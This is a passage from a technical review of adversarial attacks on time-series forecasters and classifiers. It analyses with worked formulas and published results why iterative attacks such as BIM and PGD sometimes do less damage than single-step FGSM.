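Godfrey and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall on image classifiers. With some standard step sizes, their PGD never reached the edge of the permitted region, and the effective budget was well below ε. Their attack starts at the original image, so a random start did not cause the shortfall. They fixed it by choosing the step size as if the gradient signs were random, an assumption they call almost certainly false but useful. For photographs with about 150,000 values, their rule gives a reach ratio of about 1.5 with 10 steps and 4.6 with 100. The ratio rises with the number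 of steps because a larger share of the movement cancels out in a longer run of random steps.

### Testing the formulas on the 2026 forecasting results

Su and colleagues' experiments are a good test of the formulas because BIM and PGD had the same budget, and both used ten steps and a reach ratio of 1. According to the formulas, BIM should match FGSM, which it very nearly did in most cases, and PGD should move each reading three quarters as far as FGSM on average.

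To compare that distance with a rise in MSE, suppose that an attack pushes a forecast further from its target by s. The squared error rises by

(|e| + s)² − e² = 2|e|s + s²

When the shift s is small compared with the clean error |e|, the s² term hardly matters, and an attack that moves the forecast 75% as far raises the MSE by about 75% as much. When s is large, the s² term dominates and the ratio falls towards 0.75², or 56%. On the ETT data, FGSM raised the MSE by about 6%, which corresponds to a shift of only about 3% of the clean error, so PGD's rise should be close to three quarters of FGSM's.

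The table below shows the rise in MSE caused by PGD divided by the rise caused by FGSM. The last row uses the average rises over the four models.

| Model | ETT | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| SegRNN | 0.71 | 0.73 | PGD lowered the error |
| TimesNet | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| iTransformer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Nine of the eleven ratios lie between 0.71 and 0.81. The ratios for the rises in mean absolute error, which has no squared term to distort the comparison, are nearly the same, at 0.72 for the averages on ETT and 0.74 for both FreTS and SegRNN on the electricity data.

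The transferred attacks on ETT also fit this explanation. Su and colleagues generated altered inputs on each of the four models and applied them to the other three. For every source model, PGD's average rise in MSE was 0.70 to 0.73 times FGSM's. We would expect this if PGD's changes were, on average, the same as FGSM's but about a quarter smaller, because a smaller change does less damage to any model that responds in proportion to it.

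TimesNet on Traffic, with separate changes allowed for each window, is a harder test because FGSM raised the MSE by 85.88%, which is too much to ignore the s² term. If the test set is treated as a single error, that rise corresponds to a shift of 36% of the clean error. Three quarters of that shift is 27%, which would raise the MSE by 62%, compared with the 59.57% rise PGD actually caused.

The fit is worse for TimesNet and iTransformer on the electricity data, with ratios of about 0.6. For iTransformer, BIM shares much of the discrepancy. It also fell well short of FGSM, and PGD's rise was 0.90 of BIM's. With a reach ratio of 1, BIM would have ended at the same altered window as FGSM if no gradient had changed sign, so some signs must have changed. A ratio of 1 leaves no spare distance to make up for steps that cancel. The same explanation doesn't work for TimesNet, because BIM did slightly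 more damage there than FGSM.

SegRNN on Traffic is a poor test of any attack. FGSM raised its MSE by only 0.3%, and four attacks designed for time series lowered it, one of them by 3.8%. The average ratio of 0.61 for Traffic is low mainly because it includes SegRNN.

There are other reasons not to expect exact agreement. The proof that FGSM is optimal covers only a single output, but these forecasters output 96 values, and one changed reading can push some forecasts away from their targets and others towards them. With several outputs, the gradient can change sign as the errors change, even in a linear model, although this should happen less often when the shifts are small. The rule of one change per reading also affects the squared terms differently for FGSM and PGD.

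Even so, the pattern suggests that PGD lost a quarter of the effect because it combined a random start with a reach ratio of 1, since BIM took the same ten steps without losing that much. Doubling the step size from 1% to 2% would test this. If this explanation is right, PGD should then come close to FGSM on the models that fit the formula.

### When a random start lands on the wrong side of the target

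In forecasting, a random start has a second drawback, which extra steps can't remove. It may move the forecast past the true value, which reverses the sign of the error, so the attack then pushes the forecast further in the new direction. This is worse for the attacker because the forecast first had to close its original gap to the true value.

Suppose one weight dominates the forecaster, the clean forecast is too high by 0.03, and the budget can move it up or down by at most 0.06. FGSM moves it up by the full 0.06, so the error becomes 0.09.

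PGD first shifts the forecast by a random amount between −0.06 and +0.06. If the shift is above −0.03, the forecast stays above the target, and enough steps will raise the error to 0.09. If the shift is below −0.03, which happens in a quarter of random starts, the forecast falls below the target. The attack then keeps lowering the forecast until the total shift reaches −0.06, where the error is 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03, the same size as before the attack.

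Over many such windows, the RMSE is

√(0.75 × 0.09² + 0.25 × 0.03²) ≈ 0.079

compared with 0.09 for FGSM. This is the result with unlimited steps. With a reach ratio of 1, some of the starts on the right side also fall short of the edge, and the RMSE is about 0.076.

The size of this effect depends on how the clean error e compares with the largest shift the budget allows, D = ε·Σ|wᵢ|. If D is smaller than |e|, no random start can move the prediction past the target. If D is much larger than |e|, nearly half the starts may do so, but the two edges then produce almost the same error, so the choice between them matters little.

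For a forecaster with one dominant weight, a random start lands on the wrong side with probability (1 − |e|/D)/2. Each wrong-side start lowers the final squared error by 4|e|D, so the average reduction is 2|e|(D − |e|). This reduction is largest relative to FGSM's squared error, (D + |e|)², when D is three times |e|, where it equals one quarter. Wrong-side starts alone can therefore put PGD's RMSE at most about 13% below FGSM's, if both attacks have the same budget and PGD has enough steps to reach either edge.

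The 13% limit also holds when several readings matter, because their random changes partly cancel and the forecast crosses the target less often. If 23 readings had equal weight in the example above, with the same clean error and the same D, the forecast would almost never cross the target. Crossings are more likely in forecasters that depend mostly on the latest one or two readings.

On Galib and Bashyal's temperature data, the average RMSE was 25% lower under PGD than under FGSM. Wrong-side starts could account for at most about half of this gap. The rest would have to come from PGD not reaching far enough, unequal budgets or a response that is not locally linear. PGD's steps were large enough to cross the whole range in six steps, so reach could matter only if it took fewer. In Su and colleagues' tests on ETT and the electricity data, the shifts were only a few percent of the typical clean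 error, so crossings should have been rare.

A linear two-class classifier does not have this problem, because its loss keeps rising as the score moves away from the true class. There is no target value to overshoot, so the attack moves in the same direction from every starting point.

Restarts make up for a bad random start if the attacker keeps the highest-error result for each window. In the example, the chance that two random starts both land on the wrong side is 1 in 16, and the RMSE rises to 0.087. With five starts, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 1,000. One extra run from the original window works even better on a locally linear forecaster, because it always moves towards the more damaging edge.

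Restarts compensate much less for insufficient reach when many readings matter. With 96 equal weights and r = 1, the best of 20 random starts would raise the share of the budget used from 75% to only about 81%. Doubling the step size would raise it to 100% with no extra computation.

### A step-size experiment on cybersecurity classifiers

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found a similar reversal outside time series. They attacked a small neural network with two hidden layers that detects phishing websites and malicious network traffic, and PGD was weaker than FGSM on both tasks. After reviewers questioned the result, they repeated the PGD attack with five step sizes, taking ten steps each time.

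Robustness here is the network's accuracy averaged over ten budgets, spaced evenly from 0 to 0.30 on standardised data, so a higher average means a weaker attack. On both datasets, PGD grew steadily stronger as the step size α increased, and it overtook FGSM once α was 0.05 or more.

The table below shows the results for the network-traffic dataset, UNSW-NB15, beside the values from the reach formula. Rajhans and Khawarev mention no random start, so the calculation treats the attack as BIM. The third column gives the distance the steps can cover as a share of FGSM's, averaged over the budgets like the accuracy.

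| Attack | r at ε = 0.30 | Average distance compared with FGSM | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.17 | 30% | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.33 | 56% | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.67 | 89% | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 1.67 | 100% | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 3.33 | 100% | 0.674 |
| FGSM | – | 100% | 0.713 |

PGD was weaker than FGSM at every step size too small for it to reach the largest budgets, and stronger at the two step sizes that let it reach all of them. At a step size of α = 0.005, PGD barely reduced the network's accuracy. Accuracy without an attack was 0.774 in the main experiments, which used a different sample of the test data.

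Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute PGD's weaker result to clipping. They argue that with a budget of 0.033, ten steps of 0.01 would overshoot the boundary, so clipping cuts the steps back and PGD never reaches the point that FGSM reaches. With a budget of 0.30, the steps fit inside the permitted region, and PGD is as strong as FGSM.

When a step leaves the permitted region, clipping returns it to the region's surface, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* describes. With a budget of 0.033, three steps of 0.01 change a value by 0.03. A fourth would bring the change to 0.04, so clipping reduces it to 0.033, the same change FGSM makes.

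The explanation for large budgets contains an arithmetic error, because ten steps of 0.01 cover 0.10, not 0.30. At the largest budget, PGD moves a third as far as FGSM. The pattern should therefore be the reverse of the one described, with PGD close to FGSM at small budgets and furthest behind at large ones.

They also attribute the effect to standardised tabular data. But the reach ratio depends only on the number of steps and on the step size relative to the budget, so the same shortfall can occur on any data, as it did in Godfrey and colleagues' work on images. Their advice to set α to ε/K separately for each budget fixes the problem for an attack that starts at the original input. With a random start, it would leave a quarter of the budget unused on average.

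Insufficient reach explains only part of the table. At step sizes of 0.05 and 0.10, PGD lowered the average accuracy to 0.679 and 0.674, while FGSM, with the same budgets, lowered it only to 0.713. The two attacks would have tied on a locally linear classifier, so PGD must have done the extra damage by recomputing the gradient as the network's response changed.

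## Can one step beat many when both can use the whole budget?

A single step can beat many even when the smaller steps together can use the whole budget. This happens when the loss dips and then rises again further out, because small steps stop before the dip while FGSM jumps over it. It also happens when an iterative attack passes through a damaging input and then returns a less damaging one. Researchers often assume such results can't occur. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls iterative white-box attacks "strictly stronger" than single-step ones, which is true only under conditions that BIM and PGD, as usually run, don't meet.

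### The argument that more steps can't do worse

The argument has four premises:

1. Both attacks have the same budget.
2. Both attacks try to raise the same loss, and the study scores them by that loss.
3. The input that FGSM produces is among the inputs the iterative attack tries.
4. The iterative attack returns the most damaging input it tried.

If all four conditions hold, the iterative attack returns an input whose loss is at least as high as FGSM's. This is true for each window, so it is also true for the MSE over a test set.

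BIM and PGD do not automatically satisfy the third premise. With small steps, BIM reaches the input FGSM produces only if the gradient keeps the same signs at every step. PGD starts from a random point, so it may miss that input even if the signs stay the same.

The fourth premise usually fails as well, because the update rules return the last input rather than the best one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports that the standard PGD code in three widely used libraries, Foolbox, Cleverhans and ART, always completes every step without checking for success during the run. In the paper's tests on an undefended photograph classifier, the median image needed only three steps of ε/4 to be misclassified.

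The second premise can fail when a study measures accuracy. Suppose one attack leaves a three-class model with probabilities of 0.40 for the true class and 0.35 and 0.25 for the others. The loss is 0.92, but the prediction is still correct. Another attack leaves 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for one of the others, so the loss is lower, at 0.80, but the prediction is wrong. This can't happen with two classes, because a higher loss always means a lower probability for the true class and a higher one for the only other class.

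An attacker who wants the guarantee can simply run FGSM as well and keep whichever input gives the higher loss.

### Two curved losses

Two invented losses show how the ranking can go either way. Each depends on the change δ to a single reading, with a budget of ε = 0.2. The *hill* rises to a peak halfway to the edge and falls back:

L(δ) = sin(πδ/0.2)

The *ripple* rises overall, with waves on top:

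L(δ) = δ/0.2 + 0.5·sin(2πδ/0.1)

Both are zero at δ = 0 and slope upwards there, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.2 in both cases.

| Attack | Final loss on the hill | Final loss on the ripple |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | 1.00 |
| BIM, 200 steps of 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| BIM, 10 steps of 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| BIM, 5 steps of 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| BIM, 6 steps of 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest loss within the budget | 1.00 | 1.13 |

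On the hill, FGSM overshoots the peak at δ = 0.1 and lands where the loss is back to zero. Small steps climb to the peak and stay there, because the gradient is zero at the top. (On a computer, rounding may make BIM step back and forth around the peak, but with steps of 0.02 the loss stays above 0.95.)

The hill would partly explain why Mode and Hoque found that larger budgets helped BIM much more than FGSM. On the hill, FGSM's loss rises from 0.71 at a budget of 0.05 to 1 at 0.10, then falls to 0.71 at 0.15 and zero at 0.20. BIM's loss reaches 1 at 0.10 and stays there at larger budgets.

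A forecaster's window contains many readings, and the loss may peak at a different distance for each. BIM can stop one reading at its peak while moving others further, so its effect can keep growing with the budget, whereas with only one reading of this shape it would level off. FGSM moves every reading by the same amount, so as the budget grows, increases in loss from some readings are offset by decreases from others. Mode and Hoque similarly explain that FGSM adds the full ε to every data point whether or not this helps. They did not measure the shape of the loss, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

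The ranking reverses on the ripple. The slope is 5 + 10π·cos(20πδ), which first reaches zero near δ = 0.028, where the loss is about 0.63. Beyond that, the loss falls to −0.13 near δ = 0.072 before rising again. BIM with steps of 0.001 has enough steps to reach the edge, but it turns back at the first peak every time, and more steps of the same size would not help. FGSM steps over the dip without computing a gradient there and reaches a loss of 1. The third premise fails because BIM never tries FGSM's input.

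FGSM's success on the ripple is partly luck. The best change is about 0.128, which gives a loss of 1.13, and FGSM misses that too. If the budget were 0.15, FGSM would reach a loss of only 0.75.

The ripple also matches what Kurakin and colleagues saw on photographs, where BIM stopped improving at large budgets while FGSM kept lowering accuracy. If the budget on the ripple doubles to 0.4, FGSM's loss doubles to 2 but BIM's stays at 0.63.

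Random starts are meant to help with this kind of trap. On the ripple, a quarter of PGD's starting points lie on the slopes of the best peak, and small steps from any of them reach a loss of 1.13. Another 7% lead to the edge, where PGD ties with FGSM. The remaining 68% lead to lower peaks, some of which give a lower loss than the unchanged reading. A single random start gives an average loss of 0.48, below BIM's 0.63 and FGSM's 1. If PGD uses ten starts and keeps the best result, it finds the highest peak 94% of the time. So PGD can be the weakest or the strongest of the three attacks on the same loss, depending on whether it uses restarts.

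### Steps that cycle

In the rows for steps of 0.15, the result depends on which input the attack returns. On the ripple, the first step reaches δ = 0.15 and a loss of 0.75. The gradient there is negative, so the second step returns to δ = 0, and the third repeats the first. After five steps the loss is 0.75, and after six it is 0. The same happens on the hill. An attack that kept its best input would return the same result after six steps as after five.

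Steps of 0.02 also cycle on the ripple, alternating between δ = 0.02 and δ = 0.04. The tenth step happens to end at the point with the lower loss, 0.49 instead of 0.58.

An attack with a fixed step size and no memory of earlier gradients will repeat the same moves forever if it returns to a point it has already visited. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* found that this happens often on images that PGD fails to make the model misclassify. Many of the cycles were two steps long, and they occurred on the boundary of the permitted region. The paper reports none in the interior, where the cycles on the hill and the ripple occur. It suggests this is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional box lies near its surface. A series with few readings has fewer dimensions than a photograph, so the image results don't show how common interior cycles are in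 forecasting.

Smaller steps near a peak would let an attack settle there, and momentum can break a cycle. Auto-PGD, a later attack, uses momentum and adapts its step size during the run. *SDM* (2026) notes that Auto-PGD's developers regarded PGD's fixed step as suboptimal. But when *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* compared the two attacks on image classifiers, Auto-PGD often did no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes did worse, so cycling doesn't always weaken an attack much.

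### When the gradient changes sign

The effect of a sign change depends on the step size. If α = ε/K, a reading that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the budget only when all K steps go in the same direction. Each backward step reduces the final change by two step lengths, because it undoes one forward step and takes the place of another. With ten steps, one backward step leaves the reading at 80% of the budget, and two leave it at 60%. If α is larger, so that the steps add up to more than ε, the attack can make up for backward steps that come early enough.

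A late sign change does more harm when steps are large. A backward step from the edge returns the reading to its original value if α equals ε, and moves it to the opposite edge if α is 2ε. The ranges Galib and Bashyal report allow α to be anything from a third of ε to twice ε.

Baronov and colleagues define BIM with a step size α anywhere from ε/K to ε. This may help explain the one case where their BIM did worse than FGSM, the LSTM trained on PowerCons. If α was near ε/K, readings whose gradient changed sign between steps would have ended short of the ε limit. If α was equal to ε, BIM's first step would have produced the same input as FGSM, and later steps must have moved away from it.

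On the hill, the change of sign correctly stops the attack at the peak, short of the edge. In other cases, stopping early reduces the damage, either because the loss would have risen again further out or because the study scores the attack on something other than the loss that the attack raised.

### The iTransformer results

The clearest recent example of FGSM beating BIM under equal settings comes from Su and colleagues, who attacked iTransformer on electricity data. FGSM and BIM with momentum each raised the MSE by 8.7%, while plain BIM raised it by 5.8%.

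With ten steps of ε/10, BIM did two thirds as much damage as FGSM. We would expect this if the model responds roughly in proportion to small changes and readings moved backward in between one and two of the ten steps on average.

The result with momentum supports this. The momentum version follows a running total of the gradients, and Su and colleagues keep early gradients at full weight in that total. Suppose a reading's scaled gradients over five steps are +3, +2, −1, +2 and −1. BIM uses only the sign of each gradient, so it takes three steps forwards and two back. The running total is 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5, which is always positive, so the momentum version takes all five steps forwards. An attack that ignores brief reversals like these will often end at or near the input that FGSM produces.

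This reading is an inference, because Su and colleagues report the damage and the settings but not the gradient signs. Some signs must have changed, but it is less clear why the changes reduced the damage.

One possible explanation is that the loss resembles the ripple and BIM got stuck. Another is that each reading must have a single altered value, which Su and colleagues pick at random from the competing windows. The model then receives a mixture that BIM never tested, so the second premise fails. BIM may have found a higher loss than FGSM on every separate window and still done less damage after the mixing, if its changes agreed less from one window to the next than FGSM's did.

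Two other results favour the mixing explanation. First, Su and colleagues found that BIM inputs made on FreTS raised iTransformer's MSE by 9.7% and those made on SegRNN raised it by 9.1%, while those made on iTransformer itself raised it by 5.8%. (Those made on TimesNet raised it by only 2.8%.) Second, MI-TGAM, which adds up the gradients from all the windows containing a reading, raised the error by 55.6% using iTransformer's own gradients, so those gradients were useful when combined across windows. Testing BIM and FGSM on this model and dataset without the rule would help separate the two explanations. Su and colleagues ran such a test only for TimesNet on Traffic, where BIM did exactly as much damage as FGSM, with or without momentum.

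A change of sign can help an attack on one model and hurt it on another, as the TimesNet results on the electricity data show. BIM did slightly more damage than FGSM to TimesNet, 6.9% against 6.6%. But when Su and colleagues fed the same perturbed inputs to the other three models, BIM raised their MSE by an average of only 2.09%, compared with 3.76% for FGSM. Adding momentum to BIM brought the average up to 2.78%. The adjustments BIM made between steps appear to have suited TimesNet but not the other models.

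### Gradient masking

*Gradient masking*, where a model's gradients mislead an attack even though damaging inputs exist, could also explain a strong single step. Athalye and colleagues studied it in nine defences from a 2018 conference. Seven relied on missing, random or unusable gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking. One is a one-step attack that does better than an iterative one, which they say probably means the iterative attack became stuck during its search. The others include transferred attacks that beat white-box ones, random sampling that finds damaging inputs when gradient-based attacks don't, and attacks that fail even with an unlimited budget. They caution that these signs may not fit every case of masking.

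The first sign is weaker evidence against an undefended forecaster than against a defence. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. An attack with ten steps of ε/10 and a random start can lose to FGSM even on a linear model, because its steps total only ε and the best point within the budget may be farther than that from the start. A search can also get stuck on an ordinary curved loss such as the ripple, where each gradient is correct but gives only the local slope. Restarts or larger steps would fix this without changing the gradients.

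iTransformer shows two of the signs on the electricity data, because FGSM beat BIM, and the inputs transferred from FreTS and SegRNN beat BIM's own. But the success of MI-TGAM counts against masking there, since that attack used the same model's gradients.

Masking can still occur without a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained three ordinary convolutional networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. PGD and similar attacks failed on some images even with an unlimited budget, because numerical errors made the computed gradients zero. A different loss function solved the problem. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, had already found masking in networks that they trained to protect the privacy of the training data, although Mahmood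 and colleagues believed that all earlier examples came from defences against attacks. Their training method limits the size of each gradient and adds noise to it. With some settings on one of their two networks, PGD's success rate levelled off below 100% after about ten steps.

However, zero gradients can't explain why FGSM would beat BIM. If the gradient is zero at the original input, both attacks leave the input unchanged. Masking can favour FGSM only if the first gradient is useful and the later ones are misleading.

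Squared error also makes one common source of zero gradients unlikely in a forecaster. With cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the true class approaches 1, so an attack on a very confident and correct classifier has almost no gradient to follow. The gradient of the squared error is instead proportional to the forecast error, so it tends to grow as the attack succeeds.

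### What happened in the 2023 study?

The rankings Galib and Bashyal reported probably have more than one cause. The table below shows how much error BIM and PGD added on average, as a percentage of the error FGSM added. For Eye State, it compares the drops in accuracy instead.

| Dataset | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 100% | 67% |
| Humidity | 101% | 83% |
| Wind speed | 100% | 71% |
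| Electricity use | 30% | 76% |
| Hurricanes | 76% | 81% |
| Eye State | 33% | 92% |

FGSM and BIM nearly tie on temperature, humidity and wind speed, as they would on a locally linear model if both had the same budget and BIM could reach the edge of it. With steps of at least 0.1 and a budget of at most 0.3, BIM needs no more than three steps to get there. Strong curvature is unlikely on these three datasets, because curvature like that of the hill or the ripple would have separated the two attacks.

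On the electricity-use data, budgets of 0.3 for FGSM and 0.1 for BIM would explain most of the gap between the two attacks. If the model were linear and its average RMSE under FGSM were 0.256, those budgets would give an average RMSE of about 0.10 under BIM. The actual figure was 0.093.

The results for individual models also suggest that BIM had a smaller budget. Its RMSE on the electricity data lies between 0.08 and 0.10 for all seven models, although they include recurrent, convolutional and hybrid designs. A smaller budget would affect all seven alike, while a trap like the one in the ripple probably would not.

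On Eye State, BIM again did about a third as much damage as FGSM. A smaller budget for BIM would explain this too, but the evidence is weaker because accuracy doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the budget. On both datasets, PGD did much more damage than BIM. If the models were close to linear, this means that PGD also had a larger budget than BIM.

Readers can't confirm this, because Galib and Bashyal don't give the budget for each result. Unequal budgets would make the first premise false, and the comparison then wouldn't show whether one step is better than many. Sign changes could also be the cause. With α close to 2ε, a reading could jump from one edge of the allowed range to the other on BIM's last step, and the attack would return that input.

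PGD's weakness is harder to explain because it appears even on the three datasets where BIM matched FGSM. Galib and Bashyal report a number of steps only for adversarial training, where they use five, and not for the attacks on the test data. If those attacks also took five steps, the lowest possible reach ratio is 5 × 0.1/0.3, or about 1.67. PGD would then use about 97% of the budget on average on a locally linear model, so short reach alone can't explain why it added only 67% to 83% as much error as FGSM.

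Random starts on the wrong side of the target could explain part of the rest. On the temperature data, these starts and the slightly short reach could together lower PGD's RMSE from 0.089 to about 0.075, but its actual RMSE was 0.067.

Fewer steps would fit better. With three steps of 0.1 and a budget of 0.3, BIM would reach the edge of the budget and tie with FGSM, while PGD would use 75% of it. PGD's average in the table is also about 75% across the five forecasting datasets. But a budget about a quarter smaller for PGD would give much the same figures. Galib and Bashyal report neither the number of steps nor the budget for these attacks, so we can't tell from the published results which explanation is correct.

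## Do recurrent and convolutional models respond differently?

Recurrent and convolutional networks pass gradients back to the input in different ways, but experiments have not found that either type is consistently easier to attack, or that single-step attacks are consistently stronger than multi-step attacks against either type. Mode and Hoque found a CNN more vulnerable than an LSTM and a GRU, while Galib and Bashyal found a GRU and a plain RNN more vulnerable than a CNN. The two LSTMs were the least vulnerable models in Galib and Bashyal's forecasting results.

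### How the gradient forms in a recurrent network

To attack a recurrent network, an attacker writes it out as a chain of copies of the same layer, one per reading, and runs backpropagation along the chain. Take a plain RNN with one hidden unit, h_t = tanh(w·x_t + u·h_{t−1} + b), and a forecast ŷ = v·h_L. The chain rule gives

∂ŷ/∂x_t = v · [u(1 − h_L²)] · … · [u(1 − h_{t+1}²)] · (1 − h_t²) · w

Each expression in square brackets is the effect of one hidden state on the next, and the gradient for the reading at time t contains L − t of them. In a network with many hidden units, each expression is a matrix called a Jacobian.

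If u is 0.9 and the hidden state stays near 0.5, each bracket is about 0.675. With Galib and Bashyal's window of 23 readings, the gradient for the first reading is then 0.675²², or about 0.0002, times the gradient for the last. With the 60-day window that Mode and Hoque used for share prices, the first reading's gradient is less than a ten-billionth of the last's.

When the bracketed factors are above 1, the gradient grows instead. If u is 1.5 and the hidden states are near zero, 22 of these factors multiply to about 7,500. At that rate, a change of 0.001 in the first reading would move the last hidden state by 7.5, but tanh keeps that state between −1 and 1. The gradient therefore gives an accurate estimate of the effect only for much smaller changes.

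The gradient's sign, however, is still correct. The weights v, u and w are fixed and 1 − h² is always positive, so raising a given reading always moves the forecast in the same direction. BIM therefore ends at exactly the same input as FGSM if it has enough steps to reach the edge of the budget, even though this one-unit RNN is far from linear. Curvature makes the two attacks end at different inputs only if it changes the gradient's sign. This can happen in a larger RNN because its units may push the forecast in opposite directions, and the balance between them shifts as the readings change.

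Gates slow the fading. An LSTM updates its cell state by c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·g_t, where f_t is the forget gate, i_t the input gate and g_t the new content. Along the direct path from one cell state to the next, the gradient shrinks only by the factor f_t. If f_t stays at 0.97, the first of 23 readings keeps about half its influence. The GRU has a similar path. *SegRNN* (2023), which introduced the recurrent forecaster that Su and colleagues later attacked, gives the GRU's update as

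h_t = (1 − z_t)·h_{t−1} + z_t·h̃_t

where z_t is the gate and h̃_t is the candidate for the new state. The factor on the direct path is 1 − z_t.

Gates also let the gradient change sign in a network with only one unit. Suppose the old state is 0.5, the candidate is 0.2 and the gate is half open, and that the gate and the candidate depend only on the latest reading. Suppose also that, per unit rise in that reading, the candidate rises at a rate of 0.48 and the gate at a rate of 1.0. The rising candidate adds 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24 to the slope of the output. But opening the gate further replaces more of the old state with the lower candidate, which subtracts 1.0 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.30. The slope is therefore −0.06, so the output falls as the reading rises.

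If changes to earlier readings have already lowered the old state to 0.4, the gate subtracts only 0.20 and the output rises. FGSM computes every gradient sign at the original window, so it would change this reading in the wrong direction. BIM would correct the direction once the earlier readings had changed enough.

### How it forms in a convolutional network

Take a CNN with one filter of length 3. At position j it computes s_j = a₁x_j + a₂x_{j+1} + a₃x_{j+2} + b, then applies the ReLU. If the forecast is a weighted sum of these outputs with weights v_j, the gradient for a reading away from the ends of the window is

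∂ŷ/∂x_i = a₁·v_i·on_i + a₂·v_{i−1}·on_{i−1} + a₃·v_{i−2}·on_{i−2}

where on_j is 1 if s_j is positive and 0 if it is not.

In a convolutional network, the gradient has no term that shrinks with the age of a reading, so an early reading can have as large a gradient as a late one. Adding layers widens the span over which readings interact. In the nine-layer network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked, each value in the last convolutional layer depends on 40 consecutive readings. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among the values it averages, while max pooling passes all of it to the largest value.

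Such a network is exactly linear until a ReLU switches on or off or max pooling selects a different value. These switches can change a gradient's sign or create a gradient where there was none. Suppose every filter output that depends on one reading is negative, and the closest to zero is −0.02. The reading's gradient is zero, so FGSM doesn't change it. BIM doesn't change it at first either, but if a neighbouring reading raises that output by 0.01 per step, the ReLU is on after three steps. If BIM takes ten steps in all, it can move the reading in the remaining seven. This case should be uncommon in a network with dozens of filters, because at least one will usually be on.

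### What the sign function discards

The attacks use only the sign of each gradient, so a reading with a gradient of 0.0002 moves as far as one with a gradient of 1. When gradients fade toward the start of a window, an attack can still change the early readings, but those changes have little effect because the gradients there are small.

The damage still depends on the sizes of the gradients, since the largest possible shift in a locally linear forecaster's output is ε times the sum of their absolute values. If the gradient is multiplied by 0.675 for each reading further back, that sum is about 3.1 times the last reading's gradient, however long the window. With a factor of 0.97 and 23 readings, it is 16.8 times. So if two networks are equally sensitive to the latest reading, the one with the longer memory can be more than five times as vulnerable.

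An attack leaves a reading unchanged only if the computed gradient is exactly zero. ReLUs and max pooling can cause this in a CNN, while in a recurrent network the gradient has to round to zero. If a gradient starts near 1 and is multiplied by 0.675 at each time step, it takes more than 200 steps to round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the forecasting windows in these studies have at most 120 readings. Saturation can make the gradient zero sooner, because the tanh of any number above about 9 rounds to exactly 1, which makes the computed slope zero.

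### What the equations predict for one step and many

Three expectations follow from these equations. They are derivations, not experimental findings:

- **Recurrent networks with short memories** should make PGD less predictable. If gradients shrink by 0.675 per reading, the forecaster behaves as if it had about five equally important readings. With a reach ratio of 1, PGD would still use 75% of the budget on average, but the standard deviation across windows would be about 14 percentage points, compared with 3 for 96 equal readings. Random starts would also land on the wrong side of the target more often.
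- **Gated networks** have an extra source of sign changes, so FGSM and BIM should differ more often on them than on a plain RNN of the same size. BIM should gain if it can correct its direction and still cover enough distance.
- **Convolutional networks** should give nearly equal results for FGSM and BIM at small budgets, when few ReLUs switch. At larger budgets, BIM can use the new gradients that appear.

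None of this gives FGSM a general advantage on either type.

Mode and Hoque's power data fit the expectation about gates. BIM raised the RMSE 1.3 times as much as FGSM on the CNN, 1.9 times as much on the LSTM and 2.0 times as much on the GRU. On share prices, however, the ratios were 2.2, 2.1 and 2.2, with no sign of a difference between model types. In Baronov and colleagues' tests on classifiers, BIM had its largest lead on a CNN and was the weaker attack only on an LSTM.

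### Direct tests on LSTM classifiers

Some researchers doubt that gradient attacks work properly on recurrent networks. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) argue in *TSFool* that an RNN's cyclical computation "prevents direct model differentiation". They acknowledge that unfolding the network into a chain makes it differentiable, but consider this inefficient and hard to scale to long series.

Their own experiments give little support to the stronger claim. They trained LSTM classifiers on ten UCR datasets and ran several white-box attacks:

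| Attack | How it works | Success rate | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step of 0.3 | 72.1% | 0.002 |
| PGD | Up to 100 steps of 0.1, budget 0.3 | 76.8% | 0.133 |
| Auto-Attack | Combines several attacks, budget 0.3 | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| DeepFool | Heads for the nearest class boundary | 81.6% | 0.028 |
| JSMA | Changes the values with most influence on the output | 83.5% | 1.029 |
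| C&W | Searches for a small change that alters the class | 69.9% | 3.202 |

These averages leave out each attack's best and worst dataset. Wang and colleagues treat PGD and BIM as the same attack and don't mention a random start, so their PGD is what this report calls BIM. Its steps could add up to 33 times the perturbation budget, so the attack was not held back by steps that were too small or too few.

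The success rates look modest partly because the classifier's clean accuracy seems to limit them. On the six datasets with two classes, the strongest of these attacks reach almost exactly that accuracy and go no higher. We would expect this if the rate counts changed predictions and the attacks leave already wrong predictions alone. DeepFool, which relies on gradients but has no fixed budget, came within one percentage point of this ceiling on all six, so the LSTMs' gradients were clearly usable. FGSM took 0.002 seconds per series and had no visible problem with efficiency.

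PGD beat FGSM on eight of the ten datasets. The widest gap was on PPOC, a two-class dataset where the classifier was 78.7% accurate. FGSM succeeded on 42.3% of the series and PGD on 60.5%, while Auto-Attack reached 78.7% with the same budget. Adversarial examples therefore existed for every correctly classified series, and FGSM failed to find one for nearly half of those series.

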